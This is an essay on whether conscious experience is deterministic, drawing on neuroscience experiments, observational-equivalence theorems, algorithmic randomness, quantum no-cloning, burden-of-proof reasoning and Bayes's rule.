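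*Action fluency and conscious intention* (Huang, Seghezzi and Haggard, August 2026) found the opposite result with a more natural task. People typed as many words as they could from a category such as animals. Tones sometimes interrupted them between words, and they said whether they had been about to type the next word and, if so, which one. In two experiments with 51 people in total, the researchers estimated that conscious intentions arose more than a second before the action. In the second experiment, activity resembling the readiness potential was stronger before "yes" answers.

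The two studies may have measured different things. Someone about to type "giraffe" has to find a word as well as prepare a movement, and can be aware of the word before preparing to move their fingers. The estimate of more than a second also depends on a statistical model of when people would have typed if the tone had not interrupted them. Still, if Huang and colleagues are right, Libet's clock method failed to capture an early stage of conscious intention, and much of the gap he found may come from that method.

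### Early beginnings and fixed outcomes

These disputes mostly concern when a decision begins and when the person becomes aware of it, not whether earlier states fix its outcome. An unconscious process that begins ten seconds before a decision could still end either way, and even a decision made consciously at the last moment could be fully determined by the state of the brain just before it.

Libet (1999), in *Do We Have Free Will?*, held that people could still consciously veto a movement after the readiness potential had begun. John-Dylan Haynes, who led the brain-scan studies, told Medical Xpress (2008) that his team did not yet know whether people could reverse a decision the brain had prepared.

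Libet averaged brain activity recorded before movements, so his averages could not show how often a build-up occurs without a movement following it. Averages taken before switches in binocular rivalry have the same limitation. His students sometimes felt an urge to move and did not act on it. A better test would look for build-ups in continuous recordings and count how many end in a movement. Gavenas and colleagues cite one such attempt, in which researchers predicted movements with 78% accuracy, but only about 0.6 seconds ahead. They also cite evidence that people can cancel a movement until about 200 ms before it. A determinist can reply that whatever makes someone cancel a movement also has causes.

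As in the models of rivalry, the noise in the accumulator model need not be objective chance. Bogler and colleagues point out that nobody has directly measured the fluctuations the model assumes. Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential*, notes that real neural noise is correlated over long periods, so its present value gives some information about later values.

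Some of the noise may have identifiable causes. Han and colleagues describe experiments in which people were more likely to press a key while breathing out. But the link to the readiness potential is uncertain. If breathing shifts activity towards the threshold, the potential should differ between breathing in and breathing out, and *No evidence for modulation of the readiness potential by respiratory phase* (2026) found no such difference. *Moderate manipulation to somatosensory feedback does not affect Libet-style intentional action* (Shum, Galang and Brass, 2025) tested whether sensations from the hand also contribute. In that study, 78 people held a hand in cold water before the task, and the researchers found no effect on the decisions.

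Brain activity may also become less noisy as a decision approaches. In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action* (Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues, 2018), people waited for a stimulus and could skip ahead. Their brain activity varied less from trial to trial shortly before they chose to skip, and the drop was larger than when they skipped on instruction. The accumulator model could reproduce this only if its noise decreased before the action. This suggests that the brain prepares the action more consistently than it would by waiting for a random fluctuation, though chance could still play some part.

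### MacKay's argument

Even with perfect recordings, a scientist could not always tell people what they are going to do. In 1960 the British neuroscientist Donald MacKay imagined showing a person with a completely deterministic brain a prediction of her next choice. Reading and believing the prediction would change her brain, so the prediction, based on its earlier state, might no longer be correct.

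The scientist could try to allow for this by finding a prediction that would come true if she believed it. But MacKay argued that such a prediction would be correct only if she believed it, so she would not be making a mistake if she rejected it. He concluded that no complete prediction of her choice exists that she would be right to accept and wrong to reject, whatever an onlooker might know.

For example, suppose the woman is choosing between two buttons, and her brain and the announcement together determine which one she presses. She can then respond in four ways.

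| Her response to the announcement | If told "left" | If told "right" | Correct announcements |
|---|---|---|---|
| She goes along with it | Left | Right | Either |
| She presses left regardless | Left | Left | "Left" |
| She presses right regardless | Right | Right | "Right" |
| She does the opposite | Right | Left | None |

In the last row, every announcement is wrong, even though the process involves no chance. An engineer could get the same result with a switch that turns a lamp off when the announcement is "on" and on when it is "off". So the failure of an announced prediction is not evidence against determinism. The scientist could still write the correct answer on paper and keep it hidden until after the button press. MacKay accepted this, since his argument assumed a mechanical brain.

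The second and third rows also limit the argument. If the woman will press left whatever she hears, she would be wrong to reject the announcement "left". MacKay's conclusion is more convincing for a complete description of her brain or her experience, because believing the description and rejecting it are different states, and the description can match only one. Either way, researchers who want to know how well brain activity predicts decisions should keep their predictions hidden until the person has decided.

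## Why observation alone cannot separate determinism from chance

Brain recordings predict perceptions and decisions better than guessing, but they leave most of the variation unexplained. Neuroscientists may explain far more of it with better instruments. Even then, their recordings alone could not show whether the rest came from objective chance or from causes they had missed. The reasons lie partly in the logic of the claim that consciousness is deterministic and partly in the mathematics of deterministic systems.

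### A claim that no search can refute

Determinism implies that every event has some earlier condition that was sufficient for it. This is harder to refute than "all ravens are black", which one white raven would disprove. Suppose a woman's coffee tastes sweet, and researchers check a thousand features of her brain without finding out why. The sufficient condition may be a feature they did not check. Explaining that taste and a million others would not prove determinism either, because the next one might have no sufficient condition. Each explanation would also be provisional, because a condition is sufficient only if the same result follows every time it occurs, and nobody can check every time.

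*Between Analytic and Empirical*, by the philosopher J. W. N. Watkins, compares determinism to the claim that a house is haunted. Rustling at night is slight evidence of a ghost, but a quiet night doesn't refute the claim, because ghosts are often invisible. Similarly, each law that scientists discover can look like evidence that strict laws govern everything, but when an event seems to follow no law, a determinist can always say that we don't know the law. Watkins still thought determinism was either true or false and open to rational inquiry, even though no observation could refute it.

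His later paper *Confirmable and Influential Metaphysics* (1958) treats the correspondence between mental and physical events in the same way. The dependence thesis also has this form, since it claims that every difference in experience has some corresponding physical difference. Researchers who fail to find that physical difference may have looked in the wrong place. So a failed search cannot refute either of the two premises that together imply that experience is determined.

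Such claims can still conflict with testable theories. Textbook quantum mechanics is incompatible with determinism, so evidence for that theory counts against determinism unless a deterministic rival, such as Bohm's theory, fits the evidence equally well. Bennett (1963), in *The Status of Determinism*, adds that experience is at least relevant to the question. Following Kant, he argues that each explanation scientists find goes a small way towards verifying determinism and each failed search goes a small way towards falsifying it, though neither process can ever be completed. By contrast, no experience is relevant to whether there are goblins that have no effect on anything.

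### Coin tosses from a deterministic rule

One might still expect deterministic and random processes to leave different kinds of records. The doubling map, a very simple deterministic rule, shows that they need not. Take a number x between 0 and 1, double it, and drop the whole-number part:

x → 2x mod 1.

Starting from 0.7, the rule gives 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and so on. Suppose an observer can see only whether each number is in the left half of the interval (below 0.5) or the right half. The record begins right, left, right, right, left.

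In binary notation, the first digit after the point is 0 for numbers in the left half and 1 for numbers in the right half. Doubling shifts every digit one place to the left, and dropping the whole-number part removes the digit that crossed the point. The record therefore lists the binary digits of the starting number in order. If the starting number is chosen at random, with every part of the interval equally likely, each digit is 0 or 1 with probability 1/2, whatever the other digits are. The record then has exactly the same statistics as a series of fair coin tosses.

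The random choice of starting number matters. If the start is exactly 0.7, the record soon settles into a cycle of four results. But numbers with repeating digits are so rare that the probability of choosing one at random is zero.

An observer who knows the first ten binary digits of x knows ten results, counting the present one, and nothing about the eleventh. Each further result requires one more digit. Predicting a thousand results would require knowing x to about one part in 10³⁰¹. If the interval were a metre long, 116 digits would already locate x to within about 10⁻³⁵ metres, far more precisely than any instrument can measure.

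Small errors grow just as quickly, which makes the map chaotic. Starting at 0.7001 gives the same first twelve results as starting at 0.7, but a different thirteenth.

In *Determinism and Indeterminism as Model Artefacts*, Nolland (2025) has the observer divide the interval at 1/3 instead, into a lower part A and an upper part B. When x is in B, the probability that it goes to A next is 1/2 if the previous value was in A, but only 1/6 if the previous value was in B. The details that the observer cannot see show up as a dependence on the past. Similarly, if the length of one percept in binocular rivalry helps to predict the length of the next, something unrecorded probably carries over between them. This does not show that the unrecorded process is deterministic, because random processes can also depend on their past.

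### What the equivalence theorems prove

Two models are observationally equivalent if they give the same probabilities for everything anyone can observe. Werndl (2009), in *Are Deterministic Descriptions And Indeterministic Descriptions Observationally Equivalent?*, explains how to replace any random process that moves in steps with a deterministic one. Each state of the deterministic process is a complete list of what happens at every time, past and future. The law moves the list along by one place at each step, and the observer sees only the current entry. If each set of lists has the same probability as the corresponding set of histories in the random process, no observation can distinguish the two processes.

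Werndl calls this construction a "cheat" because its states simply encode the future. It would give the coffee drinker a hidden list of every taste she will ever have. Nobody has reason to believe in such a list, but no record of her tastes could refute it.

A random process can replace a deterministic system only under certain conditions. Werndl assumes that observers can distinguish only finitely many values. She also assumes that no part of the system's set of states with a probability strictly between 0 and 1 maps exactly onto itself after some number of steps. She proves that, under these conditions, at least one observed value can be followed by more than one value, however fine the observations are. The deterministic four-state brain does not meet the second condition. It has so few states that an observer who could tell them apart could predict everything. A system can meet the condition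 without being chaotic. For example, a point that moves round a circle by the same irrational fraction of a turn at each step meets it, even though points that start close together always stay close together.

These theorems matter more because some of the equivalent models are standard in physics, not artificial. One describes a billiard ball on a table with a convex obstacle, and others describe hard balls that bounce off one another. For some of these systems, mathematicians have proved that a suitable coarse observation gives results as independent as rolls of a die.

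The equivalence can also hold under finer observation. As Nolland reports, Donald Ornstein and Benjamin Weiss proved in 1991 that a random process can match certain chaotic systems to any chosen accuracy. The process stays in one state for a while and then jumps at random to another. For any small positive number ε, there is such a process whose state is within a distance ε of the deterministic system's state, except in cases with a total probability below ε.

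Werndl proved a similar result for systems that move in steps, and extended it to continuous time in 2011. But she also found that, under mild conditions, a process like coin tossing, in which each result is independent of the last, cannot match a deterministic system at every level of detail. An observer who sees ten digits in the doubling map finds that each state has only two possible successors, though which one comes next still looks like a coin toss.

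In *The Transcendental Character of Determinism*, Suppes (1993) concluded from the work of Ornstein and Weiss that observation cannot refute either determinism or indeterminism. He called the issue transcendental because any general answer goes far beyond the available evidence. He also conjectured that, for most physical processes above a certain complexity, observation cannot distinguish a deterministic description from an indeterministic one.

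Nobody has proved this for a brain, and Suppes notes that the theorem does not cover quantum phenomena. The result about hidden lists applies most widely, since it covers any random process that moves in steps. The billiard examples show that a deterministic equivalent can sometimes be a realistic physical model, but Werndl knew of no proof that every random process has such a model.

Equivalence also depends on what people can observe, which mathematics alone cannot settle. *On two mathematical definitions of observational equivalence* (Belanger, 2013) points out that under Werndl's formal definition, a coin that lands heads 10% of the time would be equivalent to one that lands heads 90% of the time, because swapping the labels turns one into the other. Requiring the labels to match solves that problem, but someone must still use knowledge of the instruments and the system to decide which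 observations to compare. For example, two models of a brain might predict the same scalp recordings but different activity in individual neurons.

### Does finer observation favour determinism?

The philosopher John Winnie argued in 1998 that evidence can favor a deterministic model over a random one even when both fit the same observations. Suppose that each time scientists improve their instruments, they find that an apparently single state is really several, and the differences explain some of the earlier randomness. A random model can still fit the observations at each stage, but every improvement requires a new one, while the same deterministic model fits throughout. Winnie thought this gave scientists good inductive reason to believe the deterministic model. Researchers reason similarly when they expect new predictors to explain more and more of what people see.

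Werndl, in *Evidence for the Deterministic or the Indeterministic Description?*, replies that Winnie's argument works only if the system can in principle be observed to any degree of precision. Otherwise the same pattern of discoveries could occur in a random world. For example, in a variation on the doubling map, each state consists of just twenty binary digits. At each step the first digit disappears, the others move along, and a new last digit appears by objective chance.

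| Digits the observer can read | Results known in the doubling map | Results known in the twenty-digit process |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 30 | 30 | 20, because there are no more digits to read |

Observers who improved their instruments from one digit of precision to ten would find exactly what Winnie describes, but they would be wrong to infer that the process was deterministic. They could discover the mistake only by using an instrument precise enough to look for a twenty-first digit.

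Neuroscientists are in a similar position, because they cannot record the state of every molecule in a brain. Textbook quantum mechanics also places limits on measurement that better instruments could not remove. Werndl does not conclude that the choice between models is always arbitrary, since a well-confirmed wider theory may support one of them.

### Withholding belief in both

Nolland recommends believing only what the equivalent models have in common. For the doubling map, this is the set of possible left-right records and their probabilities. The starting number determines which record occurs in the deterministic model, while a series of chance events does so in the random model. Neither model explains why this record occurred rather than another, because the deterministic model leaves the starting number itself unexplained. Nolland therefore remains neutral about which model is right,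 and even about whether the difference between determinism and indeterminism corresponds to anything fundamental in nature.

One objection is that new evidence may distinguish models that are equivalent today. A better instrument could separate the doubling map from the twenty-digit process. Theories in which wave functions collapse at random times can also make different predictions from standard quantum mechanics for experiments that nobody has yet performed. A result favouring random collapse would count against Bohm's theory. Nolland accepts this objection and recommends neutrality only while the models agree about everything that scientists have established.

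The objection shows that experiments can decide between particular theories, but not that they can decide between determinism and indeterminism in general, because someone can always construct another deterministic model to fit the new results. That model might be contrived, and most scientists would have good reason to reject it, but they would be relying on more than the observations.

Nolland's doubt about whether the distinction is fundamental is harder to defend. The two models differ on whether the same complete state could have had a different future. That looks like a factual question about the world, even if nobody can settle it. The equivalence theorems justify uncertainty about which model is right, but they give little reason to doubt that there is an answer.

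### Why a random sequence is hard to recognize

No one can tell from a finite record of someone's experiences alone whether a deterministic or a random process produced it, even if the record looks random. A fair coin can produce any finite sequence, including a thousand heads in a row, and so can a deterministic program that stores the sequence and prints it.

Even very simple deterministic programs can also pass statistical tests for randomness. Suppes describes a row of cells, each containing a 0 or a 1, that all change at once by a fixed rule. If a cell and its right neighbour are both 0, the cell takes its left neighbour's value. Otherwise, it takes the opposite of that value. The sequences this rule generates pass many tests for randomness.

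Under a stricter definition, developed by Andrey Kolmogorov and others, a sequence is random if no program much shorter than the sequence can produce it. A million alternating zeros and ones are not random in this sense, because a short program can print them. Most sequences are random, because there are far more sequences than short programs. Fewer than one in 500 sequences of any given length can be produced by a program at least ten binary digits shorter.

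To prove that a sequence is not random, it is enough to find a short program for it. Proving that a long sequence is random is much harder. In *Information-Theoretic Limitations of Formal Systems* (1974), Gregory Chaitin showed that any consistent set of mathematical axioms has a limit L, beyond which it cannot prove that any particular sequence needs a program longer than L. The argument runs as follows:

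1. Write a program that checks every possible proof from the axioms, one after another, until it finds a proof that some sequence needs a program of more than a million digits. The program then prints that sequence.
2. This search program can be short. Apart from the rules for checking proofs, it needs only about 20 binary digits to specify the number one million.
3. If the search program has fewer than a million digits and finds such a proof, it prints a sequence that supposedly needs a longer program. This is a contradiction.
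4. So if the axioms are consistent, no such proof exists.

Yet almost every sequence of two million digits needs a program of more than a million digits to produce it. Mathematicians can know this about the sequences as a group without being able to prove it for any particular one. A proof may be possible for shorter sequences, so Chaitin's theorem does not apply to every finite record.

Even a proof that a sequence is random in Kolmogorov's sense would not refute determinism, because a deterministic process can produce a sequence that no short program can. The doubling map does so from almost every starting number. Suppes gives an example from Newtonian gravity. Two equal masses orbit each other in ellipses, while a third body, too light to affect them, moves up and down a line through their centre of mass, at right angles to the plane of their orbits. The times between its successive crossings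 of that plane, rounded down to whole numbers of units, form a sequence. If the ellipses are not too elongated, every infinite sequence of whole numbers above a certain minimum corresponds to some starting condition. With one number standing for heads and another for tails, the system can therefore produce any sequence of coin tosses.

Certified randomness from Bell experiments avoids this problem only by adding assumptions about the devices that produced the numbers.

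### Running the same brain twice

The most direct test of determinism would be to run the same state twice. Nobody can return a brain to exactly the same state, but suppose researchers could restore the woman's brain and surroundings to their state at six in the morning, let the day run until noon, and ask her how the coffee tasted. Restoring her brain would also erase her memory of earlier runs, so the researchers would have to keep records outside the restored region.

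If she gave the same report every time, the evidence for at least virtual determinism would grow. If each run had a 1% chance of producing a different report, the chance of 300 identical reports would be only about 5%. Identical reports would still not prove that the taste itself was the same each time, because if the link between brain and experience involved chance, the taste could vary without changing her words.

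If her reports differed, researchers would have to ask how exact the restoration had been. Resetting the doubling map to ten correct digits reproduces ten results but does not determine the later ones. A brain could behave the same way if tiny differences grew. Different reports after an approximate restoration would therefore show only that the restored features were not enough to determine the taste, which would not refute determinism.

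Quantum mechanics makes it even harder to restore a brain to an exact earlier state. Researchers would need either a copy of that state or a full description from which to rebuild it. Measuring the brain to get that description would generally change its state. The no-cloning theorem, which William Wootters, Wojciech Zurek and Dennis Dieks published in 1982, rules out a machine that copies every unknown quantum state.

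The electron in the coffee machine shows why. Its state has an amplitude of 0.6 for the left exit and 0.8 for the right. Suppose a copier turns "left" into "left, left" and "right" into "right, right". Quantum mechanics requires the copier to act on each part of a combined state separately, so it would produce

0.6 (left, left) + 0.8 (right, right).

Two independent copies of the original state would instead be

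0.36 (left, left) + 0.48 (left, right) + 0.48 (right, left) + 0.64 (right, right).

These are different states. In the first, the two electrons always leave by the same exit, and in the second they often leave by different exits. The copier therefore works for "left" and "right" but fails for the combination.

The theorem allows approximate copies and copies of states that someone already knows how to prepare. It therefore matters how much physical detail determines an experience. If neurons' connections and firing rates are enough, researchers might be able to restore everything relevant without copying any quantum states, but they might not be able to if the effects of single molecular events can grow large enough to change the taste of coffee.

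In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asks whether anyone could copy enough of a person's brain to predict that person's choices, or at least to give accurate probabilities for them. He speculates that some quantum states left over from the early universe might affect brains, and that nobody could know even the probabilities of these states. If neurons amplified the effects of these states, no machine could give accurate probabilities for people's choices, as physicists can for the decay of radium atoms. Aaronson presents this as a possibility that scientists could one day refute, for example by building a machine that predicted people well.

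His proposal is compatible with deterministic laws. The early state of the universe could fix everything that happens later, even though nobody inside the universe could learn enough about that state to predict it.

Even restoring a woman's exact quantum state before each run of an experiment would not settle whether her experience is deterministic. Suppose she reported a bitter taste on some runs and a sweet taste on others. On the textbook account of quantum mechanics, the difference would be due to objective chance. On Bohm's deterministic theory, it would come from the particles' hidden positions, which the restored wave function does not fix and nobody could control precisely enough to restore.

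## Who bears the burden of proof

Observation alone cannot settle whether consciousness is deterministic, so people on both sides argue that their view should be accepted until there is evidence against it. Some critics doubt that experiments on simple choices, such as when to move a finger, tell us anything about complex decisions. In *Julian Baggini on free will* (2022), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, the biologist Jerry Coyne replies that "the onus is on them" to give evidence. Libet proposed that people should instead believe in undetermined free will until contrary evidence appears.

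Both are claims about the burden of proof, the obligation to give reasons for a claim before others have to accept it. The idea comes from law, where it works differently.

### Burdens and standards in court

Suppose a woman sues a café, claiming that its staff carelessly served her coffee hot enough to burn her. She has a burden of production, the duty to offer some evidence. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* explains that the party with this burden loses if nobody offers any. She also has a burden of persuasion, the duty to convince the judge or jury by the end of the trial. According to *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010), the burden of persuasion stays with one party, while the burden of production can pass back and forth. Some lawyers add a tactical burden. If the woman produces a doctor's report, there may be no rule requiring the café to answer it,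 but the café will probably lose if it doesn't.

The law also specifies how convincing the evidence must be. Prosecutors have to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt. In civil cases the usual standard is a "preponderance of the evidence", meaning the evidence for a claim is more convincing than the evidence against it. The US Supreme Court confirmed in *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025) that civil courts need a special reason, such as a statute, to demand more.

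Lawyers conventionally interpret a preponderance as a probability above 0.5. Cheng (2013), in *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, argues against this, partly because it leads to a paradox. Suppose the staff were careless with probability 0.7, and the coffee caused the burn with probability 0.7. If these are independent, the probability of both is only 0.49, so the woman loses even though each part of her case is probable. Cheng proposes that courts instead compare competing accounts by the ratio of their probabilities. The woman's account is more probable than any of the three alternatives (0.21, 0.21 and 0.09), so she could win.

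That may be a good rule for courts, but her account is still slightly more likely to be false than true. The same arithmetic applies to the argument that experience is determined, which requires both the dependence thesis and determinism in the brain and its surroundings. Someone who gives each premise a probability of 0.7 and considers them independent should give a probability of 0.49 that both are true. The conclusion could be somewhat more probable than that, since experience might be determined even if the brain is not.

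### Why courts need a default verdict

A court that leaves a case undecided still favours one side. If the judge said that nobody could tell whether the staff were careless, the woman would get no compensation, as if she had lost. The law therefore sets in advance which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive.

The American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore called this the risk of non-persuasion and gave an example from outside the courts. One man wants an investor to put money into his property, and another wants the investor to refuse. If the investor remains in doubt, he keeps his money, so only the man with the property has to persuade him.

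Gaskins, a critic of how people use burdens of proof, complained that public debate increasingly relies on the argument "I am right, because you cannot prove that I am wrong". This is the argument from ignorance, which infers that a claim is true because nobody has shown it to be false, or false because nobody has shown it to be true. Ronald Allen replied that courts may legitimately argue this way because they have to decide under uncertainty. Courts also add to their ignorance by refusing to hear some kinds of evidence, such as second-hand reports. *You Prove It! Why Should I?* (1994) reports that Gaskins thought rules about the burden of proof compensate for such gaps.

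A default verdict doesn't require a belief about what happened. In *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place*, Dare and Kingsbury (2008) point out that the presumption of innocence requires a court to treat the accused as innocent, not to believe that they are. They describe a New Zealand case in which police found marijuana in a man's pocket during an illegal search. Because the court cared about his rights as well as the truth, it dismissed the charge over the search, even though the evidence was clearly relevant to whether he had the drug.

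Nobody has to decide whether the coffee they drank at noon could have tasted different. Someone who finds the evidence inconclusive can suspend judgment for years, and doing so doesn't settle the question in favor of either side.

### Burdens in ordinary argument

Many philosophers nevertheless think that arguments outside court need presumptions. Nicholas Rescher treats a presumption as a claim that people may accept provisionally until they have good enough reason to give it up. For example, a woman who sees a cup on the table may assume it is there without first proving that her eyes work. Godden and Walton (2007), in *A theory of presumption for everyday argumentation*, survey Rescher's account and several others. They treat presumption as a status that a claim has in a discussion, which shifts a burden of proof to the other side.

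Douglas Walton also distinguished a burden that lasts for a whole discussion from one that concerns a single point within it. Suppose a man argues that a café is the best in town and mentions that a critic praised it. If his friend replies that the critic is the owner's brother, the man has to answer the objection, whoever had the burden at the start.

Dare and Kingsbury think unequal burdens are justified much less often than people suppose. They judge an unequal burden by whether it helps an activity achieve its aim. When a handyman borrows a ladder, the owner should have to show it is safe, because an unnecessary delay is better than a fall. But when the aim is truth, protecting one view from criticism usually makes mistakes harder to find.

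Dare and Kingsbury's main example is the cause of stomach ulcers. In the early 1980s doctors blamed excess acid. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren began reporting in 1983 that a bacterium was involved, and their 1988 trial clearly demonstrated its role. The US National Institutes of Health did not recommend antibiotics as the standard treatment until 1994. Dare and Kingsbury think that doctors wrongly treated the acid theory as the default. They add that new theories often need more work, but only because supporters of the old theory have already done theirs. They also concede that existing treatments were safe and effective, which gave doctors a practical reason for caution.

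There are exceptions even when the aim is truth. Tax authorities make taxpayers prove their income because taxpayers have the records, and this helps bring out the facts. The same rule doesn't help with determinism, because neither side has privileged access to the causes of experience.

Keith Lehrer remarked that arguments about the burden of proof are generally unproductive and best left to the courts. *Burdens of proof and the case for unevenness*, by Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster, distinguishes the obligation to have enough evidence for what one believes from the obligation to give arguments in a discussion. Lehrer seems right about belief, where only the evidence matters, because assigning the burden to a claim's opponents doesn't make the claim more probable. But a discussion goes better if people who make claims are ready to give reasons for them.

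### Russell's teapot and Flew's presumption

Bertrand Russell's *Is There a God?* (1952) gives a well-known example of the burden of proof outside law. Russell imagined someone claiming that a china teapot, too small for any telescope to reveal, orbits the sun between Earth and Mars. Nobody could disprove this, but it would be absurd to conclude that nobody should doubt it. Russell added that if ancient books affirmed the teapot and schools taught children about it, doubters would seem eccentric, although the evidence would be no better.

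People are right not just to doubt that there is such a teapot but to believe that there isn't one. They know that teapots are made on Earth, and they have no reason to think that anyone sent one into that orbit. This background knowledge is evidence, and it justifies the default.

An indeterminist can compare undetectable hidden causes to Russell's teapot, and a determinist can compare objective chance to it. But we have reason to doubt the teapot because we know where teapots come from, and we know far less about whether nature contains objective chance. The comparison therefore shows that neither view is true just because nobody has refuted it, but it gives no reason to believe that either is false.

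Flew (1972) defended a more careful default in *The Presumption of Atheism*. He argued that debates about God should start from "negative" atheism, by which he meant merely not being a theist. His presumption does not favour "positive" atheism, the claim that God does not exist. It is a rule of procedure, like a court's presumption of innocence, and good enough reasons can defeat it without showing that it was the wrong place to start.

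Flew also considered the old legal maxim that the burden of proof lies on the person who affirms, not on the one who denies. He found that it gives no guidance by itself, because people can word either side of a dispute positively. For example, "every experience is determined" and "some experiences happen by chance" are both affirmations. Flew instead based his presumption on the aim of gaining knowledge. Knowing something requires adequate grounds, so anyone who claims to know that God exists must first explain what they mean by "God" and then give such grounds.

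This reasoning supports the view that, by default, no one should claim to know that consciousness is deterministic or that it involves chance. A determinist should also say at the start whether earlier states strictly fix experience or only make one experience overwhelmingly likely, and how much of the world those states include.

### An argument between three people

Suppose three friends disagree about whether consciousness is deterministic. Dora says it is and challenges the others to prove otherwise. Ian says it isn't and challenges Dora to prove that it is. Una says nobody has shown either.

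Dora has made a claim, so she should give reasons for it. She could support both premises of the argument for determined experience, or find another argument. Saying "prove otherwise" doesn't give a reason, and if she means that her view must be true because nobody has refuted it, she is arguing from ignorance. If she accepts only observations as proof, her challenge is also impossible to meet, because no recording could show that an event had no hidden cause.

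The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky issued a similar challenge in *Determined* (2023), asking opponents to show him a neuron that is a "causeless cause" or acts independently of its biological past. In his review, John Martin Fischer objects that Sapolsky fails to distinguish causation from deterministic causation. An opponent of determinism needs only an event that the past influenced but did not fully determine.

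Ian's reply is ambiguous. If he means only that he doesn't accept Dora's claim, he doesn't have to prove that chance exists, and his view is the same as Una's. But if he means that the past doesn't determine some experiences, he needs evidence, as Dora does. For example, he could try to show that undetermined events in neurons change what people feel. If he inferred that claim from Dora's failure to prove determinism, he would be arguing from ignorance.

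Una makes a claim about the evidence, so she should be able to answer the best arguments on both sides. Balaguer tries to do this, and concludes that people should remain neutral. A lack of proof does not make determinism and chance equally likely, so Una would go too far if she inferred that they are. If she said that nobody could *ever* find out which is true, she would need to argue for that too.

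The tactical burden moves as Dora and Ian exchange arguments.

| Argument | Reply | Who needs another argument? |
|---|---|---|
| Dora: brain scans predict which button people will press | At 60% accuracy, they leave 97% of the uncertainty | Dora |
| Ian: synapses fail unpredictably | Unmeasured molecular causes could explain the failures | Ian |
| Ian: Bell experiments show that nature is random | Bohm's deterministic theory predicts the same results | Ian |
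| Dora: Bohm's theory shows that nature is deterministic | Textbook quantum mechanics also fits the results | Dora |

None of these replies proves the opposite view. When Ian points out how much the scans leave unexplained, he weakens Dora's argument but gives no evidence that the rest is chance. Una can accept every reply in the table without taking a side.

A failed search is good evidence that something is absent if the search would very likely have found it. If Una looks in a small cupboard and sees no coffee, she can conclude that there is none, because she would almost certainly have seen it. Dora cannot rule out chance in the brain this way, because current recordings would look much the same with or without it.

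### Four proposed defaults

Determinists sometimes say that science presupposes determinism. Honderich claimed that neuroscientists everywhere understand a cause as something that makes its effect necessary, but their models of synapses and spikes are statistical. A more plausible claim is that researchers should keep looking for causes. Dare and Kingsbury's test could justify putting the burden of proof on anyone who wants to stop looking, because the search helps researchers find whatever causes exist. But researchers can follow this rule without believing that every event has a cause, just as a detective can investigate every unexplained death as a possible murder without believing that they were all murders.

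Honderich also appealed to experience, noting that no spoon had ever levitated at his breakfast table. He inferred that every event has an explanation that makes it necessary. This argument relies on evidence rather than treating determinism as the default, and Balaguer thinks it is a poor one. People constantly encounter events that nobody can explain deterministically. A coin lands heads, one of two children exposed to chickenpox falls ill, or a car runs out of petrol after 314 miles rather than 314.0001. Hidden causes could have determined all of these events, but that possibility is not a reason to believe they did. The absence of levitating spoons also does little to support determinism over the view that causes only make ordinary events overwhelmingly likely.

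Simplicity doesn't shift the burden either. If simpler theories are more likely to be true, a determinist who shows that her theory is simpler has met part of her own burden. If simpler theories are only more convenient, she has a reason to use determinism but not to believe it. She would also have to show that determinism is simpler. Bohm's deterministic theory, for example, avoids random collapses but adds exact particle positions.

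Libet treated undetermined free will as the default because people feel that their choices are open. He accepted that neither determinism nor its denial had been proven, but thought that this nearly universal feeling was evidence of conscious control over the brain. He asked why people should not believe in undetermined free will until real contrary evidence appears, since the belief fits their deep feeling that they have it.

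The feeling of free choice may be evidence, but its appeal is not. Russell made a similar point about religion: belief in Father Christmas is useful in the nursery, but that doesn't make him real. Flew's discussion of religious experience suggests that people who say they have experienced God need an answer to critics who doubt that such experiences are a kind of perception. People don't perceive their own neurons, so Libet similarly needs a reason to think that someone who feels free to choose either of two drinks is perceiving that nothing in their brain has settled the matter. The feeling also concerns only choices, so it doesn't support a default view about whether experiences such as the taste of coffee are determined.

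Indeterminists may say instead that quantum theory has made chance the norm, so determinists now have to prove their case. Many people assumed determinism while Newton's physics prevailed, but *Why the Classical Argument Against Free Will Is a Failure*, an article by Balaguer in The MIT Press Reader, concludes that today's best physical theories leave the question open. Balaguer sees no good evidence for any deterministic or indeterministic account of wave function collapse. He adds that Bohm would have claimed only that there was no evidence *against* his theory.

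Quantum mechanics removed an old reason for assuming determinism, but it didn't establish that some events happen by chance. If most physicists prefer an indeterministic account, their reasons may be good evidence for it, but their preference alone doesn't oblige anyone to agree.

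## How to weigh evidence for a claim that is hard to test

Someone who suspends judgment about determinism can still ask which way the evidence leans. Either determinism or chance can be made to fit any observation, but that doesn't make them equally reasonable. Laudan's *Demystifying Underdetermination* rejects the assumption that a hypothesis can be faulted only if it can't be reconciled with the evidence. If a woman finds her coffee tin empty, she could suppose that a burglar broke in, took only the coffee and repaired the lock. That would fit everything she sees, but it is far more likely that she finished the coffee yesterday.

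### Bayes's rule

Bayes's rule, named after the eighteenth-century minister Thomas Bayes, gives the amount by which evidence should change someone's confidence. In its odds form, it is

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. For example, suppose a woman thinks it equally likely that her husband or her daughter made her coffee. Her husband forgets the sugar eight times in ten, and her daughter twice in ten. If there is no sugar in the cup, the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4, so the odds are now four to one that her husband made it.

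If both hypotheses make a result equally probable, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, however striking the result is. For example, a fair coin and the doubling map with a random starting number would each produce twenty "lefts" in a row with a probability of just under one in a million. An observer who saw this might suspect a broken recorder, but would have no more reason than before to prefer the coin to the map.

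### When prediction stops improving

Suppose researchers show people a barely visible patch thousands of times and use brain recordings to predict each time whether they will see it. As the researchers measure more, their accuracy rises to 75% and then stays there. Nobody has done this experiment, and all the probabilities below are invented.

Dora, the determinist, thinks hidden variables explain the remaining errors, while Ian thinks chance does. Suppose the probability of accuracy levelling off like this is 0.3 if Dora is right and 0.6 if Ian is right. Someone who began with even odds should now put the odds at two to one for chance, a probability of about 0.67. The table shows how much this result depends on the assumptions.

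| Odds before | Probability of levelling off under determinism | Probability under chance | Odds after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2 to 1 for chance |
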